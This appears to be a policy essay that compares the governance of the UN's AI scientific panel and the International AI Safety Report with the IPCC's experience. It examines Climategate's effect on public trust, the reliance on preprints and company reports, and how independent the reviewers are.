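A paper that came out of a July 2024 workshop proposed two separate reports. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative hosted the workshop. For the first report, the UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would work together over several years on a wide range of risks and benefits. For the second, a separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments could help choose that group's questions but would have little say in its text.

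The independent report would need a permanent host, and none of the three candidates was ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical expertise but few members, and China was not one of them. The OECD had long experience producing annual reports but a narrow membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had a broad membership but uncertain funding. Whoever hosted the report, the two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither should have to wait for the other. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, called the plan "the beginnings of a solution".

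Governments have followed about half of the paper's proposal. There are now two assessments, divided much as the paper suggested, with a broad UN report and a narrower one on advanced AI. But the UN Panel is less like the IPCC than the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose members the General Assembly appoints and whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model and thought it would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The UN Panel has to assess both the benefits and the risks of a technology that changes every few months.

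The UN's design came out of long negotiations. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the idea to an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. Member states endorsed the idea in 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details. In May 2025 the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. An advisory council could amend the experts' report and would approve it, deciding by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, so no single country could have blocked a sentence.

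The states did not adopt this. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel's administration and more say in nominating its members, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The states also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the Panel has to write its own, whereas the IPCC's member governments decide its rules.

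Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might understate the risks of AI and still lack the political weight that comes from involving governments. The first concern looks exaggerated so far, since the Preliminary Report discusses loss of control and the UN Panel devoted its first thematic brief to a breach by AI agents. The second is harder to dismiss, because no government has had to accept any of the findings.

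The independent Safety Report still has no permanent international home, so it is less secure than the paper recommended. The two projects are also more closely linked than the paper proposed. It suggested that they share advisers, but Bengio has a leading role in both. This makes coordination easy, but an attack on his judgement could hurt both assessments.

### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

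The Competitive Enterprise Institute has complained that the IPCC stresses risks and plays down uncertainty and good news, that it pressures scientists to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with people who share their politics. The institute also feared that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies released them.

The glacier error gives the first complaint some support, since the authors presented a baseless claim as very likely. But one error does not establish a general bias, and the IPCC's other critics accuse it of the opposite bias. Neither AI body has the power to approve models. The complaint about author teams deserves more attention, because governments voted in the UN Panel's members. The limit on members per nationality prevents any one country from dominating the Panel, but it can't ensure a range of opinions about AI.

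People who admire the IPCC worry instead that governments will weaken the findings. Hughes and colleagues describe how government negotiators have reworded the IPCC's summaries and removed whole sections. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure on any AI equivalent, because leading AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Pouget and colleagues, who wanted the UN to follow the IPCC's example, conceded that this might be too ambitious, since later bodies of the same kind had not been as influential.

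The founders of both AI bodies kept governments away from the text, which addressed the admirers' worry more than the think tank's. Their rule does nothing to prevent groupthink or excessive pessimism, which independent experts can fall into on their own.

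## How much trust did the IPCC lose?

Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, so people who accept the findings do so largely because they trust the experts. The IPCC's crises offer only patchy evidence of how a scandal might affect that trust. Most of it comes from the United States and concerns the emails, not the false glacier date. Pollsters also usually asked about "scientists" without mentioning the IPCC.

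### The fall in trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares two national surveys of American adults. The first, of 2,164 people, ran in October and November 2008, a year before the emails appeared. The second, of 1,001 people, ran around New Year 2010, less than two months after they appeared. Both samples came from an online panel that a polling company had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The table also includes the paper's figures for May 2011.

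| Share of American adults who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| say global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| say human activities are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| are somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| trust scientists as a source of information about it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Trust in scientists fell by nine points, but they remained the most trusted source by a wide margin. At New Year 2010, 56 per cent of Americans trusted television weather reporters on global warming, 51 per cent trusted President Obama and 36 per cent trusted the mainstream news media. Trust in the news media had fallen by eleven points, according to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial. Some of the scientists' loss may have been part of a general loss of trust in public sources of information.

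The second survey also included direct questions about the emails. Only 29 per cent of respondents had heard of them, and about a quarter of all respondents had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 per cent said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43 per cent said it had made no difference and 5 per cent said it had increased their trust. So roughly 13 per cent of American adults said they had lost trust because of the emails.

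That figure depends on people's own accounts of whether and why they changed their minds. Someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could easily say that the emails had reduced his trust. There were also only about 240 followers, so the percentages for them could be off by around six points.

Most of those who lost trust were already inclined to doubt climate science. Among people who followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. Leiserowitz and colleagues used a regression to separate the influence of several characteristics. The best predictor of lost trust was an individualistic worldview, which usually goes with opposition to government action on climate change, and conservative politics came second. Age, education, income, sex and race together predicted almost nothing. The researchers compared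 the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot.

### Trust in the IPCC by name

Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011), in *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, surveyed 571 television weather forecasters in January and February 2010 because they believed that forecasters could become an important source of public education about climate change. The forecasters rated their trust in sources of information, including the IPCC, from 1 (strong distrust) to 4 (strong trust). Those who had followed the Climategate email story gave the IPCC an average of 2.2, and those who had not gave it 2.7. Climate scientists got 2.8 and 3.2 respectively. Peer-reviewed journals got about the same rating from both groups.

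The half-point gap may not reflect damage done to the IPCC. The researchers had no ratings from before the emails, and they warn that forecasters who already distrusted the IPCC may have been more likely to follow the story. Their other results make this quite plausible. Followers gave lower ratings to eight of the eleven sources on the list, including the National Weather Service and political leaders, who had little to do with the emails, so they may simply have been more distrustful people.

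The IPCC was also the least trusted scientific source on the list, even among forecasters who had not followed the story. Liberals rated their trust in it at 2.9 and conservatives at 1.8, a much bigger gap than the one between forecasters who had followed the story and those who had not.

Of the forecasters who followed the story, 42 per cent said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. Those with the strictest professional certification responded much like those with none, and politics and prior belief were again better predictors of how forecasters responded than certification was. An assessment body therefore can't assume that technically trained readers will judge a scandal on its technical merits.

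### Other things that changed at the same time

The steep fall in Americans' belief in global warming began before the emails were leaked. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* reports a survey of 1,500 adults that ended on 4 October 2009, more than a month before the leak. In that survey, 57 per cent thought there was solid evidence of rising temperatures, down from 71 per cent in April 2008. Pew worded its question differently from Leiserowitz but got the same pair of figures. If Pew was right, the emails can't have caused most of the fall in belief.

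Jon Krosnick, a Stanford University researcher who had polled Americans on global warming since the 1990s, disputed Pew's figures. He called the decline "implausible" in the Washington Examiner's *Poll: Americans' belief in global warming cools*, and his own surveys had found belief steady at around 80 per cent since 1997. Because pollsters disagreed about whether belief had collapsed before the scandal, it was hard to tell how much the scandal had added to any decline.

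The fall in trust in scientists is harder to date than the fall in belief. Leiserowitz's team measured trust only in autumn 2008 and at New Year 2010, so the nine-point fall could have happened at any time in those 14 months. They also mention two other polls from 2009, taken two weeks apart with identical questions, which found an 11 per cent drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. A recession is unlikely to change opinion that much in a fortnight. But different organisations ran the two polls, and differences in how they recruited respondents could explain some of the drop.

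Other factors may have contributed to the decline. Unemployment had risen from 6.6 per cent in October 2008 to 10 per cent, and people worried about their jobs may have worried less about the climate. Newspaper coverage of global warming had fallen to about a third of its 2007 peak before the Copenhagen summit briefly revived it. The second survey also followed an unusually cold and snowy December. That December's weather can't explain the declines pollsters had found earlier in 2009, but Krosnick argued on Big Think that lower temperatures in 2008 had influenced some people, especially those who already had little trust in climate scientists. Pew Research Center's *Searching For Clues in the Global Warming Puzzle* looked for an explanation of the earlier fall and found that "no single factor emerges".

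Later research casts doubt on the recession as a cause. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication studied 1,043 people interviewed in 2008 and again in 2011, so it could see whose opinions had changed. According to a summary by NCEL, an association of environmentally minded state legislators in the United States, the study found no link between a worsening local economy and people's beliefs about the climate. Beliefs did change with the environmental voting record of each person's representative in Congress. The researchers concluded that people were taking their cue from politicians.

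Political cues and the emails overlap as explanations, because most people never read the emails and learned what they supposedly meant from politicians and commentators. A survey therefore cannot easily show how much of the resulting loss of trust was due to the scientists who wrote the emails and how much to the politicians who used them.

### How long the public paid attention

*Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes how William Anderegg of Princeton University and Gregory Goldsmith of Oxford University used Google searches to study how long public interest lasted. In November and December 2009, searches for "climategate" halved every six days after their peak and were down to a tenth of it after 22 days. News of the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which broke at about the same time, faded at the same rate, though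 it drew far more searches.

The researchers also tracked searches for "global warming hoax" as a rough sign of scepticism. These searches rose sharply with the scandals but soon returned to their earlier level. There were more in the year before the emails and the glacier error than in the year after. Anderegg concluded that scientists were wrong to believe the two events had permanently damaged public trust.

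That is more than the data can support. In Hope (2014), *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*, Goldsmith himself warned against guessing people's motives from their searches, and the published article concedes that the data give no insight into changes of opinion. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may believe it is one or may be looking for a rebuttal. A person who decides in one evening that scientists are dishonest has no reason to search again. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming* added that the researchers had relied on a British study to show that searches track public interest, a link that might not hold for Americans.

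A separate analysis by Valdez and Nerlich (2012) does support the narrower claim about attention. They found that the emails and the Copenhagen summit together had no visible effect on searches for "global warming", while searches for "climate change" jumped and then dropped to their lowest level since 2004. Most of the public had evidently stopped paying attention, whatever they now thought of the scientists.

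The search data provide one of the few direct comparisons between the emails and the glacier error. Searches rose much more after the emails than after the glacier story, which produced only a small rise. People were apparently more interested in scientists' private conversations than in a wrong date on page 493 of a technical volume, even though only the date was an error in an IPCC report.

### Opponents did not forget

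People who already opposed climate policy behaved differently. Lewandowsky's *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest* (2014) repeated the search exercise and added a count of pages on sceptical websites. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On While Public Demands* (2014) reports that new or updated pages on the 20 most widely read of these sites rose from 2,169 in 2010 to 5,450 in 2013. Google News, by contrast, returned only 329 stories about the scandal for May and June 2014. Lewandowsky told DeSmog that the scandal was "the gift that keeps on giving" for anyone who wanted to spin a conspiracy theory. The page counts do not measure readership, but they show that writers on the sceptical sites still found the emails useful.

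Opponents of the IPCC probably had little trust in it to lose, but the affair gave them material to use against climate scientists, and some were in a position to act on it. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called on the US Department of Justice to open criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Phil Jones and Michael Mann, whose emails had attracted the most attention, received death threats, and Jones later said he had considered suicide. National averages of trust don't capture these effects, which were among the most serious consequences of the affair.

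### What governments did

Governments don't answer opinion polls, so their trust in the IPCC has to be judged by their actions. Nobody has shown that the two outcomes that look bad for the IPCC would have been different without the emails. A climate bill that had passed the US House of Representatives in June 2009 stalled in the Senate, which was preoccupied with health care during a deep recession, and the Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty.

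Governments also kept the IPCC. They had decided on its next full assessment before the scandals broke, and they did not cancel it afterwards. The IPCC was publishing that assessment in parts when Anderegg and Goldsmith's study came out in 2014. Governments' decision to continue suggests that the scandals did not destroy the IPCC's standing with its main users. But they may have trusted it less than before and kept it anyway, because the work was already planned, they had no comparable body to turn to, and they had spent two decades building this one.

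### The likely cost to an AI assessment

If a new AI body had one scandal, most of the public would probably never hear about it, and those who lost trust would probably be mostly people already suspicious of its work. The nine-point fall in trust in scientists is the best available figure for the total loss, and the emails probably account for only part of it. By May 2011, after both the emails and the glacier error, trust was at 76 per cent, slightly higher than at New Year 2010. The surveys are not precise enough to show a recovery, but they show no sign of a second large fall caused by the glacier error.

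However, climate scientists may have started with more trust than an AI panel would. In 2008, 83 per cent of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, and the IPCC had recently shared a Nobel Prize. Few people have heard of the UN Panel or the Safety Report, so many could first learn of either one through a scandal. The American figures also come from a public already divided by party over climate change, and opinion about AI may not divide along the same lines.

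The surveys do not show whether admitting a mistake quickly limits the damage. The IPCC expressed regret over the glacier paragraph on 20 January 2010, about two weeks after Leiserowitz's team finished their second survey. Maibach's team were still questioning forecasters then, but they asked only about the emails. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to read the same story with either a prompt correction or a delayed or grudging one, then compare how much they trusted the authors.

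Timing could matter more to the AI bodies than the average loss of trust. The emails appeared a few weeks before Copenhagen, when even brief attention could do harm. A scandal in the month before the General Assembly's 2027 decision on the UN Panel's future could still do harm even if the public lost interest within three weeks. Governments could also drop the UN Panel more easily than they could have dropped the IPCC, because the Panel is barely a year old and the Safety Report already covers some of the same topics.

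## Can an assessment rely on preprints and company reports?

The IPCC took its false glacier date from a WWF publication, and in 2010 critics began counting how many of its other sources had never been peer reviewed. The share of unreviewed sources would be much higher in the AI assessments. AI researchers usually release their papers first as preprints, before peer review. Much of what assessors need to know about the newest models appears only in documents from the companies that built them.

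### How the IPCC handled grey literature before 2010

IPCC authors had to check each grey source, mark it as not peer-reviewed, and supply a copy that reviewers could ask to see. Harold Shapiro's committee, which reviewed the IPCC for the InterAcademy Council, thought these rules were adequate and wanted the IPCC to enforce them.

Shapiro's committee cited a count by Bjurström and Polk of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report. Articles in peer-reviewed journals made up 84 per cent of the references in Working Group I's volume on physical science, 59 per cent in Working Group II's on impacts, and 36 per cent in Working Group III's on limiting climate change. According to a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2010), the shares differ because natural scientists dominate climate research, while the social sciences, on which the second and third groups depend, are short of money.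 Only 12 per cent of all references were to social science.

In April 2010 No Frakking Consensus (2010), a blog critical of the IPCC, published a volunteer count of the references in the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers classed 5,587 of 18,531 references, or 30 per cent, as not peer-reviewed. Three volunteers checked each chapter separately, and the organisers used the result most favourable to the IPCC. The blogger contrasted this figure with a remark in the *Guardian* by an unnamed government official, who wanted the IPCC to tell people that 99 per cent of its science was peer-reviewed. The IPCC could not have defended that claim, though it could have defended using 30 per cent grey literature.

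### Why the reviewers rejected a ban

Some people who gave evidence to Shapiro's committee wanted the IPCC to cite only peer-reviewed work. The committee rejected this because the IPCC would have lost valuable information. Working Group I needed large data sets and detailed model results that journals don't publish. Working Group II used reports from farmers' cooperatives, government agencies and the World Bank, and Working Group III used company reports and figures from the International Energy Agency. At the press conference, according to Scientific American, Shapiro called for clearer guidelines and stricter enforcement, so that authors would evaluate such sources properly and flag them.

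The best argument for a ban is that the IPCC's authority comes largely from peer review. Edwards, in *Peer Review*, calls it a "bedrock norm of science" despite its variable quality, and most of what the IPCC cites has already been through it. But a ban would not have spared authors the work of judging quality. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the IPCC once cited the equivalent of 60 per cent of all indexed climate studies and now cites the equivalent of about 15 per cent. Authors therefore leave out most of the indexed literature and need a better reason for choosing a paper than that a journal accepted it.

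A dispute about African harvests shows the risk of relying on a grey source, even one quoted accurately. In 2007 the IPCC's synthesis volume, which sums up the whole assessment, stated that yields from rain-fed farming in some countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. The *Sunday Times* called this "Africagate", mainly because the figure came from a 2003 report by Agoumi that was not peer-reviewed. RealClimate replied that the IPCC had cited Agoumi correctly, but a correct citation does not show that the figure was right.

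### What changed after 2010

Governments adopted new IPCC procedures at a meeting in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC 2011). Under the literature rules in IPCC (2018), authors may not cite blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media or personal communications of scientific results, and newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources. Authors may still use reports from governments, companies, research institutes and other organisations, but they have an extra responsibility to check them. The same rules apply to papers still under review at a journal.

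If a source is not publicly available, the authors must send a copy to the IPCC's support staff. The working group's co-chairs show it to any reviewer who asks. The secretariat keeps the copy after publication so that it can investigate if somebody alleges an error.

Shapiro's committee had asked the IPCC to enforce its old requirement to mark sources that were not peer-reviewed, but the new rules have no such requirement, and authors now put every source in one reference list. In 2012 *New Scientist*, which had helped to spread the glacier date, criticised the new rules on literature. IISD (2012), a news service on environmental negotiations, reports that the IPCC issued a statement to clarify them.

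The new rules would not by themselves have kept out the glacier date. They rule out magazine articles in most cases, but the Asia chapter cited a WWF report, and reports by campaign groups are still acceptable sources. Finding the mistake would have required looking up WWF's own source for the date. The rules require authors to review the "quality and validity" of each source, which ought to include this step, but they don't say so explicitly.

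The IPCC has made no major changes to its procedures since then. *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments should review the procedures every five years and that a review is now due.

### What the AI assessments cite

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 386 references in its Preliminary Report. The table sorts the first 45 by type, based on the version the Panel cites, so a preprint counts as a preprint even if a journal later published it. The exception is the Safety Report, which appears twice, once as a preprint, and counts as a report both times.

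| Type of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Journal articles | 5 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 6 |
| Book chapters | 1 |
| Preprints | 12 |
| Documents published by AI companies | 7 |
| Reports and databases from governments, international bodies, universities and other organisations | 12 |
| News and magazine articles | 2 |

Journal articles make up 11 per cent of this sample, compared with 36 per cent in the IPCC's Working Group III volume of 2001. Computer science conferences review papers much as journals do, and counting conference and workshop papers raises the share to about a quarter. The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because the first 45 references come from pages about AI capabilities and the companies behind them. The Panel's later pages on health and education cite more journal articles.

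Companies produced at least nine of the 45 entries, counting the seven in their own row and two of the twelve preprints, which are by company researchers. One of these preprints introduces GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically useful tasks, and the other introduces Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The reference list names the company in the other seven entries, but nothing in the entries for these two preprints shows that they are company work.

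Some later entries would break the IPCC's rules. Number 378 is a Russian-language blog post by the developer SberDevices about its own model, GigaChat. The IPCC does not accept blogs, and it requires an English summary of any source in another language. The Panel uses the post only to show that Russian developers are releasing models that anyone can download, and a developer's announcement is good enough evidence for that. Number 214, a "company communication" from OpenAI about a funding round of 110 billion US dollars, is harder to defend because the entry has no web address and a reader has no obvious way to find it.

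The list also shows signs of haste. Numbers 130 and 131 are the same article in *Science*, and numbers 188, 190 and 191 are the same OECD volume. More than thirty works appear at least twice, so the total of 386 overstates how much separate evidence the Panel used. Repeated entries do little harm, but numbers 345 and 346 are more worrying. They have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must contain a mistake. The Panel's members wrote the report in about three months and evidently did not have time to check every link.

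In at least one place, the Safety Report is clearer than the UN Panel's executive summary about which claims come from companies. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary of new developments that "security analyses by AI companies" indicate that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in cyberattacks. The Panel reports a similar finding but writes only that such people "have been documented" using AI. A minister who reads the Safety Report's version knows to ask whether anyone outside the companies has confirmed it.

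Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on a draft of the Safety Report. They could point out where the writers had misreported a company document. But a company that approves a passage based on its own report has not confirmed the finding independently.

### What the word "grey" hides

Grey literature varies widely in how much trust it deserves. Preprints have not been through a journal's peer review, but one with open data and code can be more reliable than many journal articles, because other researchers can rerun the analysis and find mistakes within weeks. Without the data and code, readers have to trust the preprint's authors.

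Reports by independent evaluators often reach the public long before a peer-reviewed version does. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a study on its website that measured how long a task AI systems can complete. The UN Panel cites both that post and the later conference paper, which its reference list dates to 2026. An assessor who had waited for the paper would have been working with old results. Evaluators are not completely independent, though, because they often need a company's permission to test a model before its release, and the company can refuse next time.

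A system card is a developer's own report on the capabilities, tests and safeguards of an AI model. It may be the only public record of what the company tested before release. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests on the same version of the model. A company that warns that its model is dangerous is also advertising how powerful the model is, though readers may believe the warning because it seems to go against the company's interest.

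Press releases and marketing posts are good evidence of what a company announced and promised, and when, but poor evidence that a product works. The UN Panel's list includes a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, titled *Cloud Next '26: Momentum and innovation at Google scale*.

Readers can't tell an author's interests from a document's format. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own V3 and R1 models in technical reports that it published as preprints, so the reports look much like academic papers in a reference list.

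The strength of a source also depends on the claim it is cited for. The UN Panel first cites company documents when it states that leading developers have started to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy is the right source for what Anthropic's thresholds are, but it would be a bad source for whether they are strict enough.

### Two claims by Anthropic

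In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is led by its model Claude under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

This claim is important because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other forecast out of date. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic decided what counts as leading and the records of the work are inside the company. A model might rate another model's contribution too highly. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that could also explain some of the rise.

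Assessment writers could still use the figure if they stated that Anthropic had reported it and that Anthropic's models had done the rating. They should not turn it into a finding that AI now leads a quarter of AI research, since it covers a single company. A news story about the index would not confirm the figure, because the journalist would be relying on the same post. To strengthen the claim, Anthropic could give outside researchers a random sample of the tasks, have them rate it without seeing the models' ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

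The other claim is about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help threat actors with ample resources. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

That February, Hong and colleagues (2026) had published more rigorous evidence from a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and some without. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the people in one group were more able to begin with.

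The trial and the system card could both be right, because the trial tested older models on novices, while Anthropic was writing about a newer model and people with far more resources. Neither shows how much Mythos 5 would help a novice, which is what many governments want to know. An assessment should say that this evidence is missing instead of combining the two results into a verdict.

A ban on grey literature would have excluded both the system card and the trial, which Hong's team released as a preprint. Neither document had been through peer review, but Hong's team had a comparison group and described their methods, so their results deserve more weight on the question they tested than a company's summary of its own tests.

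### Rules that might work

The AI bodies could start by labelling documents in which a company reports on its own products, including preprints by company staff. The label should accompany each claim wherever it appears, including in the executive summary, because few ministers will read the reference list. This would be more informative than labelling everything outside the peer-reviewed literature, which the IPCC's experience suggests would fail. IPCC authors rarely applied such a label when the rules required it, and in the UN Panel's sample it would appear on most of the entries, so readers would soon ignore it.

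The UN Panel cites leaderboards and databases that their owners keep updating, so a reader who follows the link next year may find different numbers. The Panel's secretariat could save a dated copy of every web source at little cost, as the IPCC's secretariat already does for sources that are not public. If copyright or confidentiality prevented it from publishing a copy, it could show the copy to reviewers on request. Archived copies would let people check what the Panel relied on, though they would not make the sources any more accurate.

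Assessment authors could require a second source for headline claims. This rule might have kept out both the glacier date and the African harvest figure, but only if the two sources had to be independent. *New Scientist* and WWF would have looked like two sources for the year 2035, but both got it from the same glaciologist's remark. To check independence, someone would have had to trace each claim to the person who first made it and ask how that person knew.

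A strict version of the rule would exclude too much from an AI assessment. Often only the developer has tested a new model, and leaving out the developer's results could mean saying nothing about a serious risk. A better rule would let authors report a single-source claim if they attribute it to the company, but state it as their own finding only after someone independent has confirmed it.

Access to the underlying data would help most but would be hardest to get. The IPCC now publishes the data behind its tables and figures, and Skea and colleagues describe a standing task group responsible for keeping data traceable and available. AI companies have commercial reasons, and sometimes good safety reasons, to refuse the same openness. For example, detailed results showing which steps in making a pathogen a model can explain would help an attacker. In such cases, a few assessors could inspect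 the data in confidence and report what they were able to check. Readers would then have to trust the assessors, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

These rules require staff. Skea and colleagues note that IPCC chapters now have "chapter scientists", whose duties include checking references. The IPCC's procedures don't mention the role, which developed because authors needed help. Bengio and colleagues thank one person for quality control and formatting of the Safety Report's citations. AI tools could do some of the searching, but Al Khourdajie warns that even tools that provide citations sometimes misrepresent the sources, so a person still has to open the sources. If the UN Panel can't afford to have someone check all 386 references, it could begin with those that support its executive summary.

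## Who should review an AI risk report, and with what power?

An author who has misread a source will probably misread it again when checking the draft, so every assessment depends on outside reviewers. The IPCC has thousands, but their comments did not keep the false glacier date out of the 2007 report, partly because nobody made the authors act on them. The AI assessments have far fewer reviewers, with even less power.

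### How the IPCC reviews a draft

*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, produced between 2015 and 2023, had more than 700 selected authors. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as an expert reviewer, and reviewers usually get about eight weeks to comment on a draft. Governments join the experts in reviewing the second draft, and they alone comment on the final draft before their delegates meet to approve the summary.

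Authors must answer the review comments in writing, though their replies are often no longer than a sentence. Once a volume is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. Shapiro's InterAcademy Council committee used this record to trace the glacier error.

A chapter's review editors check how the authors deal with comments, advise on disputed points, and sign a written report at the end on how the review went. If experts still disagree about something important, the editors must make sure readers learn of it. But they can't rewrite a sentence or stop it from being published. The editor of a scientific journal has much more power and can refuse a paper until its authors deal with a reviewer's objection.

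The IPCC counted 78,007 comments on Working Group I's 2021 volume: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 on the final draft. Working Group II's volume received 62,418 comments and Working Group III's received 59,212. The three volumes received almost 200,000 comments in total, more than twice as many as the 2007 report and more than 250 per selected author.

### Sorting the comments

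Shapiro's committee thought the large number of comments was weakening the review. Authors had to reply to spelling corrections as well as doubts about the evidence, and they did not always consider each comment carefully because their schedule was tight.

The committee wanted the IPCC to encourage review editors to use their full authority. It also wanted the editors to summarize the most significant issues soon after each round of review. Authors would reply in detail to those issues, briefly to other substantive comments, and not at all to comments on spelling or layout.

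Sorting comments helps only if the editors recognise the important ones. The reviewer's comment that two sentences in the glacier paragraph contradicted each other might have looked like a drafting problem. AI assessments could reduce the risk of overlooking such a comment by treating any comment that questions a number in the executive summary as significant.

Under both proposals, the lead authors would still have had the final say. They could have included a claim even if an editor thought it was unsupported.

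### Who reviews the Safety Report?

The 2026 Safety Report had a serious review for a report that takes about a year. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the governments' Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individuals by name.

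Bengio's team says the writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate", but its account of the process does not mention publishing the comments or the replies. Readers can therefore find out that OpenAI commented on the draft, but not what it asked for or whether the writers agreed.

No outside reviewer can overrule the chair and his writing team, and the report's description of its process does not cover disagreements between the chair and the team. At most, a critic can hope for a published note of dissent, which the UK government's notice on procedures allows. The list of contributors includes no review editor, and the team that wrote a passage also decides whether a comment on it deserves a change.

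### Who reviews the UN Panel?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left wider outside consultation until after it had published. Its Preliminary Report was the product of three months' work and more than 60 meetings, only one of them in person. The Panel calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and the report names no outside reviewers. The Panel's 40 members come from different disciplines and can catch many of each other's mistakes, but all of them were authors working to the same deadline.

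This order is defensible because the Global Dialogue in July set the date, and the members called the report preliminary and promised to update it. But a government delegate who quoted the report in Geneva could not wait for the consultation. Comments are easier to act on before publication, when an author can change a sentence without issuing a correction.

Governments had no formal review of the draft either. The UN Panel was right not to give them a veto, but it could invite them to comment on a draft, publish their comments and leave the decision to its members. When governments commented on the second draft of the IPCC's 2007 report, Japan's asked how confident the authors were in the glacier statement, according to the InterAcademy Council's review.

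### Reviewers in a small field

Many people qualified to review an AI assessment have some tie to its authors. Of the 30 civil society organisations that commented on the Safety Report, five also employed one of its writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. The number of reviewers therefore overstates how much independent checking took place, even if nobody went easy on a colleague.

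The UN Panel's members also cite at least a dozen works that they wrote or co-wrote. The report's explanation of why chatbots write more fluently than truthfully, which few people would dispute, comes with a large diagram and draws on an article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote for a mathematical society's newspaper.

The UN Panel's Preliminary Report says that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from AI support for clinicians. Its only reference for this claim is a preprint whose first author, Bilal Mateen, is a member of the Panel. He may know more about this research than any other member, but someone else should decide how strongly to word the claim, and the report doesn't say who did.

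Bringing in outsiders would not remove the overlap. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped write the Safety Report, Alan Chan and Lewis Hammond reviewed it, and the UN Panel cites papers by all five. Hammond would be an obvious choice to review what the UN Panel writes about the risks of many AI agents interacting, but the UN Panel relies on his paper for that subject.

A ban on everyone with a connection would exclude most of the people who understand the newest systems. Dividing the work would be more practical. Specialists would judge whether the authors had missed or misunderstood any research, and someone from another discipline would check whether each source supported the sentence that cites it. Checking sources takes patience and some statistics more than knowledge of AI. Researchers could explain their own papers to the authors but would not approve claims that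 relied on those papers.

The review editors also need some independence from the authors. The IPCC is a poor model because its elected scientific leaders choose both groups. A national science academy or the International Science Council could appoint editors for either AI body, and the editors would disclose their funding and employers, as the UN Panel's members already do.

Publishing reviewers' comments would be a further protection, especially where companies review passages about their own products. If a company persuaded the writers to soften a finding, readers could see the request and judge the company's reason. Some reviewers would be less frank in public, and a company might not explain a security weakness that attackers could exploit. The editors could remove details of the weakness before publication and mark each removal.

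### Ten times faster at what?

The executive summary of the UN Panel's Preliminary Report contains a good example of what a careful outside reader might catch. It illustrates the benefits of AI agents with self-driving chemistry laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. The Preliminary Report says such systems have "demonstrated more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery".

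The summary has no references. The members make a similar claim twice in the body of the report, but there the tenfold gain is in "data throughput", the amount of data a laboratory collects in a given time. They cite references 115 and 178, which are both *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, 2025).

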